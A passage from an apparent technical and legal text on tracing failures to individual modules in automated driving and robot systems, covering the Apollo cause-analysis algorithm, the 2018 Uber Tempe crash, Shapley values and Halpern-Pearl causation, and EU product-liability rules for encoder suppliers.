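*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) automates this procedure for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's perception module detects objects, its prediction module estimates where they will go, and its localisation module estimates where the car is. The planning module then chooses a path, and the control module steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it.

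Four of these modules have an idealised substitute. The simulator stores the exact positions of every object and of the car, which gives perfect perception and localisation. The other road users follow scripted paths, which gives perfect prediction. For perfect control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path.

Planning has no such substitute. Wan and colleagues know of no planner that always finds the best path in the time available, and they point out that anyone who had one would not need to debug it. They therefore test planning by idealising everything else:

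1. Replace the outputs of all the other modules with ideal ones. If the car still breaks a rule, blame planning.
2. Otherwise, idealise one module at a time, in the order perception, prediction, control, localisation. Blame the first one whose replacement prevents the violation.

In the second step, the algorithm tries perception before prediction. A perfect prediction gives the planner the true future positions of objects, even those that perception got wrong, so trying prediction first could attribute a perception error to the prediction module.

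The first step can attribute a crash to the planner even when no planner could have avoided it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop. If it has no room to swerve, it hits the pedestrian even with perfect perception, so the algorithm attributes the crash to planning.

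After choosing a module, the algorithm looks for the message that caused the violation. For planning, this is the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. For any other module, it is the last message from which correcting the module's output would still have prevented the violation. The algorithm finds this last message by binary search. It corrects the module's output from the middle of the drive onwards and reruns the drive. If this prevents the violation, the message is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. About ten reruns are enough for 1,000 messages, provided that starting the correction earlier never makes the outcome worse.

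No two runs produce messages at exactly the same moments, so Wan and colleagues match messages across runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration, rounded to fixed units. With a unit of 0.2 metres, for example, a message sent at the point (3, 1) counts as equivalent to one sent at (3.1, 1.05) in another run.

### How accurate the algorithm was

Wan and colleagues first tested the algorithm on eight real bugs in Apollo. They searched 9,711 merged code changes for fixes related to driving violations and were able to reconstruct six of the bugs, then added two that an earlier testing tool had found. The algorithm identified the right module and a faulty message every time. But seven of the eight bugs were in planning, so always choosing planning would have identified the right module in 87.5 per cent of cases.

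The injected faults are a better test of the other modules. Wan and colleagues altered module outputs to cause five kinds of collision, for example by deleting a detected object or shifting its position. The algorithm again identified the right module every time, though only one of the faults was in localisation. It also found a faulty message in every case except one of the five control faults, where the message it reported was less than a second away from the right one.

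Each analysis took at most 21 minutes, and those of the real planning bugs took less than four. A researcher on the team who knew the software often needed half a day or more to understand one drive. In one case, the team also compared the code that ran during the faulty planning step with the code from a normal step. This narrowed the search from 400,000 lines to 53, and the cause was among them.

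Each of these tests had one known fault, and the algorithm assumes that real failures also have only one. If perception and localisation both need repair, for instance, no single replacement prevents the crash and the algorithm identifies no module. Wan and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely. They put the chance that a particular bug appears in a given mile at less than 1 in 18,000, because Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement. They put the chance of two independent bugs appearing in the same mile at less than 1 in 18,000².

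After a crash, an engineer needs to know how often crashed cars had more than one fault, which is slightly different from what this calculation measures. The faults also may not be independent, since heavy rain can affect several modules at once.

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that collisions often follow errors in several modules. The study tested Pylot, another modular driving system, with two existing programs that search for dangerous situations. It could not trace 47 of the 98 collisions found by one program, or 190 of the 265 found by the other, to errors in a single module. Most of these untraced collisions followed errors in several modules.

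To judge each module separately, Wang and colleagues compare its output with what it should have produced from its input. They count a planning error if the planned path would hit an object at the position that the prediction module supplied. This test doesn't need an ideal planner for comparison, but a planner that never moves the car would pass it. For prediction, they compare the predicted path with the object's true path, shifted by perception's error, so that a wrong starting point isn't counted as a prediction error.

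An error can precede a crash without causing it. When Wang and colleagues added random errors to the predicted paths in 100 normal drives, about 1 per cent of the drives failed with errors of up to 0.1 metres, and 17 per cent failed with errors of up to half a metre. Some of the collisions with several errors may therefore have had only one cause. Even so, the number of such collisions is a good reason to test combinations of modules instead of stopping at the first replacement that works.

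### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software and a human operator, who was supposed to watch the road but had a video playing on a phone. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

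| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
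| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated someone who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known direction. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

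The lost history is a fault in how two modules interact. Changing a classification as new data arrive is reasonable, and so is predicting a new object's path from its class. The danger came from discarding an object's history each time its classification changed. An engineer who tested the prediction module only on objects with stable classifications would have missed this fault.

The log doesn't show whether the car would have stopped if the software had kept the history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had just stayed the same for long enough to give the software a short history. The software still predicted movement along the lane, because its predictions for vehicles and bicycles favored that path. A longer history might have corrected the prediction, or that bias might have outweighed the history.

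A correct classification might not have been enough either. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only by using the speed and direction it had observed while continuously classifying her as a pedestrian. One correct classification among several wrong ones would have erased that history again. To find out which repair was sufficient, engineers would have to rerun the original software with correct classifications, with the history preserved, and with both.

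Uber's simulation can't answer these questions because it changed several parts of the software at once and didn't isolate the effect of any one change. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Among other changes, this version kept an object's history, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and handled emergencies differently. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The sensor data therefore contained enough information to prevent the crash.

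Simple physics is enough to answer other what-if questions. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for a second because Uber was worried about false alarms. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (19.3 metres per second), and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the car had braked immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed almost 27 metres to stop, so it would have reached the pedestrian's path at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have raised that speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. The suppression therefore made the crash worse, but removing it alone would not have stopped the car in time.

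Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software had switched off. Assuming ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the curve before the crash site. So any one of several changes would probably have saved her life.

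### Why the order of repairs matters

Suppose a simulated car fails in 10 per cent of its test drives. It fails in 4 per cent with ideal perception and in 5 per cent with an ideal planner. With both, it never fails. The simulation is simple enough that an exhaustive search can supply the ideal planner.

If the engineers idealise perception first, the failure rate falls by 6 percentage points, from 10 to 4. If they idealise the planner first, the later improvement in perception removes only 5 points. The planner likewise gets credit for 5 points when it comes first and 4 when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values:

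perception: (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 points; planner: (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 points.

The two shares add up to the full 10 points. The algorithm of Wan and colleagues would instead attribute to planning only the failures that remain when everything else is ideal. In 100 drives, that would be 4 failures for planning and 6 for perception, the same split as always repairing perception first.

Failure rates alone don't show how the two modules interact. If we assume that an ideal module never causes a new failure, both of the following patterns produce exactly the same rates:

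| What prevents the failure | Failures in 100 drives, pattern A | Failures in 100 drives, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Only ideal perception | 5 | 2 |
| Only an ideal planner | 4 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 4 |
| Both together, but neither alone | 0 | 3 |

The Shapley shares are also 5.5 and 4.5 in both patterns, but almost every failure in pattern A has one module to repair, whereas seven of the ten in pattern B involve both. Engineers can distinguish the patterns only if they test the same drives under all four conditions and keep the result for each drive.

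### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

The simplest test of whether something caused a single failure is whether the failure would have happened without it. This test misses both causes when each is sufficient on its own, as with the shape (a) and the shadow (b), either of which would make the toy car brake in the scene (1, 1, 1).

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that handles such cases. A model first lists the variables and how each depends on the others. An event X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

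- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- There is a way of setting some of the other variables, called a contingency, under which changing X changes the outcome. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under this contingency, even if one applies only part of it or returns other variables to their actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

For the shape a, the contingency sets b to 0. The planner then brakes only if a is 1, so a = 1 is an actual cause of the braking. By the same argument, so is b = 1. The colour c is not a cause, because the planner doesn't depend on it under any setting of a and b. A version that Halpern published in 2015 allows contingencies to use only actual values. Under that version, a = 1 and b = 1 together are the cause, and each is part of it.

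Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no definition into a score in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on X. If X is not a cause, its degree is 0. Their example is an election. In a 6–5 vote, each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

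In the toy car, b has to change before the braking depends on a, so k is 1 and the shape has a responsibility of 1/2. The shadow also has 1/2, and the colour has 0. For the stricter planner, which brakes only if it receives both cues, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, because removing either cue prevents the braking. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for both planners, so they don't distinguish the two planners as the degree of responsibility does.

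It also distinguishes the two patterns of module failures. Each module has a responsibility of 1 for a failure that either repair alone would prevent, and 1/2 for a failure that only both repairs together would prevent. Over the ten failures, perception's responsibility totals 6 in pattern A and 7.5 in pattern B, and the planner's totals 5 in A and 6.5 in B. The two modules' totals add up to 11 in A and 14 in B, which is more than the number of failures, so they can't serve as shares of a repair budget as Shapley values can.

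The degree of responsibility depends on which variables the analyst puts in the model. If we describe the toy car with u = a + b, the number of obstacle cues, then setting u to 0 prevents the braking without any other change. So u has a responsibility of 1, although a and b have 1/2 each. In the Tempe crash, an analyst could treat the changing classifications and the lost history as two variables or combine them as "tracking". Degree of responsibility measures causal dependence in the chosen model, not legal responsibility.

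### Assigning blame without a correct output

Many systems have no simulator that can supply correct outputs. The quickest alternative is to read the log from the beginning and blame the first module whose output the next one can't use. This assumes that the analyst can recognise an unusable output and that nothing later in the system would have corrected it.

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) breaks down failures by module for a robot that generates a video of its next step and copies the motion in it. Tracking objects in three dimensions failed 20.0 per cent of the time, estimating depth 12.9 per cent, calibrating the motion of the hand in the video 6.7 per cent and grasping 5.9 per cent. Choosing between videos and checking the result each failed 1.2 per cent of the time. This suggests that the robot's main weakness is geometry rather than planning.

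These rates add up to 47.9 per cent, but only 23.3 per cent of the trials on long tasks failed. They can't be shares of those failed trials, and more likely show how often each module failed when the robot used it. The robot can recover from some of these errors. For example, when object tracking becomes unreliable, the robot follows the hand in the video instead. Blaming the first error would count against tracking even if the trial succeeded because of this fallback.

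Fu and colleagues also replaced modules with simpler versions. Success on long tasks fell from 76.7 to 46.7 per cent without the fallback to the hand. It fell to 43.3 per cent when the robot reused the video from its original plan instead of generating a new one from the current scene, and to 50.0 per cent when it stopped after a failed step. The three losses add up to about 90 percentage points, more than the full system's success rate, so many successful trials must have depended on more than one of these modules.

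*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares a crash with a similar drive that went well, instead of with ideal outputs. It reconstructs the accident in a simulator and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. It then compares the messages in the two runs to find the first module that behaved differently, and searches that module's settings for one that would also have prevented the accident. Searching only one module's settings narrows the search considerably, since the Apollo driving system alone has more than 1,100 settings.

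In one example from Feng and colleagues, a car stopped dangerously in a roundabout because a red truck ahead partly resembled a red traffic light. A neural network put the probability that the car should brake at about 0.2, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, so Feng and colleagues identify the threshold as the cause. A network that could tell trucks from traffic lights would also have prevented the stop, but their method searches only the settings, so it cannot identify a frozen encoder as the cause if the encoder's weights are not among them.

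When even a comparable safe run is missing, engineers can collect statistics. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, alter the input, for example by adding fog to an image, and check whether each module's output stays consistent with its output for the original. They warn against blaming the first module that fails a check, because an earlier one may have made an error that its own checks missed. Instead, they calculate

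FCᵢ = (failed runs in which module i was inconsistent) / (all failed runs),

and divide each score by the sum over all modules. A run counts as failed if any module is inconsistent.

The method doesn't need correct outputs, but it measures consistency rather than correctness, so it does not flag a module that makes the same mistake with and without fog. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the checks may be incomplete and that their logs record what happened rather than true causal dependence.

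The scoring can also shift blame to a later module. In the railway system, a detector finds signs and passes them to classifiers. The detector's rules require only that any object it finds in a foggy image also be one it found in the clear image, so it can miss a speed sign without breaking them. The sign classifier then doesn't run on the foggy image. The algorithm adds a point to any module that ran on only one of the two images, so if the run counts as failed for some other reason, the classifier gets a point even though it never received the missed sign.

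To test the method, Chowdhury and D'Souza used it to estimate the accuracy of three separate image classifiers. The estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true values (84.9 against 83.1 per cent for one of them). This is a useful check of the counting, but none of the classifiers depended on another, so the test can't show whether the method traces an error from one module to the next.

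The same problem arises with language-model agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as searching for a file and then editing it. *Causal Agent Replay* and *CausalFlow*, both from 2026, test steps by replaying them. In a replay, an engineer restores the situation just before a step, substitutes a different step and lets the agent continue. This requires restoring the environment, which is easy for files on a test computer but impossible for an email that has already been sent. The engineer also needs to replay the original step as a control, because the agent may choose differently each time. If the agent fails in 60 per cent of replays with the original step and in 20 per cent with the substitute, the original step accounts for 40 percentage points of the failure rate. A single successful replay with the substitute is weak evidence, because 40 per cent of replays succeed even with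 the original step.

### When the modules exchange a learned vector

Idealised substitution works in Apollo because an engineer can state the correct message, for example that a pedestrian is at a given position and moving at a given speed. Nobody can write down the correct 768 numbers for a frozen encoder, because the right vector depends on what the head has learned to read, as the toy car's change of coordinates showed. A deterministic encoder also outputs E(x) every time it is given x, so the vector can be wrong only by a standard outside the encoder, such as what a head needs.

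A module that predicts future representations is easier to test than the encoder. Its correct output is the encoding of the image the robot later sees, so Zhang and Li could replace a latent-space planner's predictions with perfect ones. For the encoder, engineers have to choose among three imperfect substitutes for the correct output.

If a car fails to brake in fog, a tester can use the simulator to render the same scene without fog, re-encode it, and pass the result, E(x_clean), to the head. If the car now brakes, the fog's effect on the representation caused the failure. In a closed-loop test, the simulator must render a clear image from the car's current position at every time step and change nothing but the fog.

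This test can't show that information is missing if the encoder always discards it. The caption-trained encoder gave the same vector for every position of the bolt, so a sharper photograph would not have helped the robot arm. An engineer who treated the vector from the sharper photograph as ideal would wrongly blame the policy.

A head trained on one encoder's vectors usually doesn't work on another's, so replacing the encoder means training a new head too. Any improvement could then come from either change. To separate the two, the engineer also needs to retrain a head on the original encoder, with the same data and amount of training.

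Suppose the original system fails in 10 per cent of trials, the same encoder with a retrained head fails in 7 per cent, and a new encoder with its own head fails in 4 per cent. Retraining the head accounts for 3 points of the 6-point drop in the failure rate, and replacing the encoder accounts for the other 3. This split applies only to the kind of head tested, because another kind might extract more information from the original encoder.

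The engineer can train a probe to predict the bolt's position from the encoder's output h, then build a simple controller that takes that position as input instead of h. The engineer runs the controller once with the true position and once with the decoded one. If it succeeds with both, h contained what this controller needed, and the original policy failed to use it. If it succeeds only with the true position, either the information is missing from h or the probe can't decode it.

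To keep the original policy, the engineer can edit the vector instead. For a linear probe that predicts ẑ = wᵀh + b₀, where the true value is z, the smallest edit that makes the probe correct is

h* = h + (z − ẑ)w/‖w‖².

This works only if the head reads the property in the same direction as the probe. Suppose the toy encoder misses an obstacle and outputs (0, 0, 1), and the planner brakes only for shadows. If the obstacle probe reads only shape, editing the vector along the probe's direction would give (1, 0, 1). The planner still wouldn't brake, so the engineer would blame the planner, even though it would have braked if the encoder had output (1, 1, 1).

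## Who answers when a supplied encoder contributes to harm

A company that builds robots or cars often gets its encoder from another company. If the machine injures someone, an engineer may be able to show that the encoder contributed to the accident, but that doesn't settle whether its supplier has to pay. Suppose the supplier warns in its documentation that the encoder is unreliable at dusk, but a robot company uses it at dusk anyway and its robot hits a pedestrian. If a better encoder would have prevented the accident, this one was among its causes, but the supplier may have done nothing wrong. Under European product liability law, however, a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

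### Liability for a component and for the whole product

The main law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Only people can claim, so a worker injured by a factory's robot arm could claim under this law, but the factory couldn't if the arm damaged its machinery.

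Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it. The robot company is liable for the whole robot, including a defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to add. The encoder's supplier is also liable if the encoder was defective and made the robot defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever one pays can try to recover part of it from the other. National law determines how the companies split the amount, and the directive doesn't set a formula for this, whether Shapley values or any other. If the supplier is a small software company, the robot company may have agreed by contract not to recover anything from it.

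Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, the standard is safety and not fitness for use. An encoder can therefore be a poor choice for a delivery robot without being legally defective, whatever the philosophical accounts of function imply about whether it malfunctioned.

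### The supplier's defences

Under the directive, a component's supplier is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions to the supplier. If the encoder preserved the pedestrian's position and the planner didn't use it, the supplier has a strong argument that the robot's design was at fault. If the robot company told the supplier to compress the encoder so much that it no longer represented small objects, the supplier can cite those instructions.

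The defence is less certain if the encoder discarded information that the robot needed. The supplier could argue that choosing this encoder was a design error, especially if the documentation advised against that use. But the recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract can limit liability towards an injured person. It is unclear how much weight a court should give to a warning that only another company's engineers read.

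A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This is little help to the supplier of a frozen encoder, because the weights don't change after release. The supplier might instead try to prove that even the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Proving that it didn't know about the defect would not be enough. A supplier that never probed its encoder for pedestrians at dusk would struggle to use this defence if published methods could have revealed the problem.

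### Disclosure and presumptions

The companies hold most of the evidence about an encoder. Under the directive, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

According to the recitals, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. That would cover a table of existing test results, but probably not a new ablation experiment. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so that law determines whether the pedestrian can obtain the supplier's records if she sues only the robot company.

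A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the claimant would face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, they need only show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant doesn't need to explain what makes that system hard to understand. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

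These rules refer to the defectiveness of "the product", and it is less clear how they apply to a component inside it. When a robot drives into someone in plain view, the malfunction may be obvious, but the encoder's part in the accident is not.

### National laws in December 2026

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

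A directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law. In a country that misses the deadline, courts will have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and claimants can't be sure how far that is. National laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", although the directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary this threshold.

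National law still governs claims based on fault, such as negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for these claims but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. In October, EU lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

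### What the AI Act will require of suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm, and its strictest rules are for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 25 covers companies that supply parts of these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, rewrote the article to mention suppliers of AI models explicitly. The supplier and the company responsible for the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the company can comply with the act. The amendment also added fines for breaking this rule.

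Under a separate rule in Article 25, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An encoder without a head may not count as an AI system, in which case only the rule about written agreements would apply to its supplier.

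Neither rule applies yet. The amendment postponed the main high-risk obligations, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. ComplexDiscovery points out that the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose AI models already apply.

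For most robots and cars, Article 25 will not apply even in 2028. The act already left cars mainly to their own safety laws, and the amendment did the same for machinery. The Commission must add many of the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, including those on technical documentation and logs, but Article 25 is not among them. A robot company that wants to see an encoder's test results will therefore usually have to negotiate access in the purchase contract. Article 25 could still apply to an encoder in a medical device, or in a robot that identifies people by their faces.

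### Free and open-source encoders

Many frozen encoders are free to download. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a robot company builds such software into its product, the company, not the software's developer, is liable for any defects in the software.

Free software doesn't qualify for this exemption if a company supplies it as part of its business. If a company publishes an encoder to attract customers to its paid cloud service, a court would have to decide whether that was a commercial activity. It might also have to decide whether a file of weights is software. The recitals include AI systems but exclude information and "the mere source code of software", and they don't mention model weights. The broad definition of a component probably covers weights that a manufacturer builds into a robot.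 Whether weights are software matters more if a user adds the encoder without the manufacturer's consent, because the supplier is then liable only if the encoder is a product in its own right.

Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, doesn't require a written agreement from suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence. But this exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, which the act defines partly by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks. An encoder can support many tasks but performs none without a head, so it is debatable whether it counts as a general-purpose model.

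### Working through an accident

Suppose a supplier sells an encoder that outputs the toy car's three features, which are shape, shadow and the colour red. A second company installs the frozen encoder in a delivery robot and trains a planner on its outputs. The company's engineers don't know that the planner brakes only for shadows. At dusk, a pedestrian in a grey coat casts no shadow. The encoder outputs (1, 0, 0), and the robot drives into her and breaks her wrist.

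The claimant can claim against the robot company without finding out which module failed, because that company is liable for the encoder too. The tests matter if she also sues the supplier, or when the two companies divide the cost.

A probe trained to detect pedestrians at dusk would succeed because the vector encodes shape. That result would support the supplier's design defence, provided the robot company could realistically have trained a planner to use the same information. If the probe had failed, the supplier's position would be weaker, but the failure alone wouldn't prove a defect. The court would still have to ask whether people were entitled to expect an encoder sold for this purpose to detect pedestrians at dusk.

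For the ablation, an engineer takes daytime scenes in which the robot brakes correctly. Setting the shape to 0 has no effect, while setting the shadow to 0 stops the robot from braking. So this planner relies on shadows, which is strong evidence about the robot's design but weak evidence about the encoder's safety in other companies' robots, whose planners may use the shape.

A substitution test can show how much each company's part contributed. Suppose engineers simulate 200 encounters at dusk with three versions of the robot. The table gives the number of collisions for two possible outcomes:

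| Version of the robot | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder and planner | 40 | 40 |
| Original encoder, retrained planner | 6 | 37 |
| Different encoder with its own planner | 5 | 5 |

In outcome A, retraining the planner prevents almost all the collisions, as one would expect in this accident. The supplier could use the result to argue that the robot's design was at fault. In outcome B, retraining hardly helps but replacing the encoder does, so the encoder probably contributed to the collisions. This doesn't show that it was defective, since under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The claimant would need another reason to expect more from the encoder, such as a promise in its documentation or a legal safety requirement. The robot company would also have to explain why it chose this encoder for a robot that works at dusk.

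### The records each company would need

None of these tests is possible years later unless the companies have kept the right material.

| Question | Supplier's records | Robot company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Which encoder was running? | Every released version of the weights and image-processing code | The installed version, any changes to it, and the layer and tokens the planner read |
| Was it suitable? | Test results by lighting and object size, known failures, uses it advised against | Reasons for choosing it and tests in the robot's working conditions |
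| What happened? | Reports of similar failures from other customers | Camera images as the encoder received them, and the planner's outputs, with times |
| Can an expert repeat the tests? | Probes, labelled images and control results | The planner's weights and training data, and the simulator's settings |

Freezing the encoder makes some of this easier, because an expert with the exact image and weights can recompute its output, apart from small numerical differences between computers. If the robot company had fine-tuned the encoder, the expert would need both versions, and the company might count as the manufacturer of the modified one.

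Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so the records may be needed for a long time, but the directive contains no general duty to keep them. A court must presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and also, according to the recitals, if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. If no law required the log and the company never made one, it has nothing to disclose, and it isn't clear whether the presumption for withheld evidence could apply. The pedestrian could still rely on the presumption for complex cases, and the robot company would then have to rebut it without a record of what its robot saw.
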